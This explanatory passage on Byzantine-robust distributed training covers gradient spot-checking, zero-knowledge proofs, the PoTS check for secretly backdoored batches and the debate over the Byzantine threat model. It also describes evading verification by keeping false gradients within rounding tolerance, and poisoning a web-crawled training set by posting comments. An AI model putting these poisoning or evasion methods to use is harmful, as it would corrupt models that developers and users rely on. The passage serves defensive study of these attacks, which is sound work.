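If the server holds the data and assigns them to the workers, it can repeat a worker's computation and compare the results. Even if the server checks only a random 1% of each worker's rounds, a worker that sends false gradients in 300 rounds has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of escaping detection. But different processors round numbers slightly differently, so the server has to tolerate small discrepancies, and an attacker can go undetected by keeping its changes within that tolerance.

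Complete checking would force Byzantine workers to compute correct gradients on data that the server chose, as honest workers do, but it would not protect against bad examples in those data. Covenant's organisers hosted the training text themselves, and nearly all of it came from DCLM, a dataset drawn entirely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An attacker could therefore try to poison that run by posting comments on web pages, without owning any processors.

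When workers own private data, the server can't repeat their computation. Boudou and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that let a worker show, without revealing its data, that its messages follow from the dataset it committed to. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than calculating the gradient.

Proofs of this kind limit a Byzantine worker to data poisoning, which remains possible because the worker can commit to false data and compute on them correctly. The proofs prevent the extra harm that Byzantine workers can do to the model's performance on new data, but the best guarantee for the training loss stays of the same order.

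Sometimes the organisation that trains the model is under suspicion. *PoTS* (2025) proposes a check on whether a trainer followed the steps it declared. If the trainer secretly includes a batch with backdoored examples, the model's parameters drift from those that the declared batches would produce. The check looks for that difference, particularly in the model's last layers. *PoTS* tests it on language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. A trainer that declares poisoned data without knowing it is poisoned would pass, because the declared and actual steps match.

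### Is the Byzantine model too pessimistic?

Farhadkhani and colleagues mention critics who find the Byzantine attacker unrealistic when a trusted organisation owns the machines. Robust rules, which defend against such an attacker, can also lower accuracy when data differ strongly between workers, even if nobody attacks. A company that trains on its own cluster might therefore lose accuracy guarding against an attacker who never appears, while the real attack comes through poisoned training data.

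Supporters value the Byzantine model because it doesn't require them to guess what will go wrong. The same theorem covers sabotage, software errors and faulty hardware, provided fewer than half of the workers are affected. Planning for the stronger attacker may also weaken the guarantee for the training loss only slightly. The case for the model has also grown stronger since Shejwalkar and colleagues published their critique in 2021. The main question then was how many phones an attacker could compromise, but Covenant and Agora have since accepted messages from machines whose owners nobody had vetted.

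Supporters of the Byzantine model have the better argument about open training runs, but its critics do when a company controls its own machines. A company that fears hardware errors can check a sample of the computations at lower cost than changing how it averages every gradient.

The worst case in the Byzantine model also leaves out some attacks. It lets a minority of workers send any message, but it doesn't cover a few bad examples spread over nearly all workers, which is how poisoned web text reaches a training cluster.
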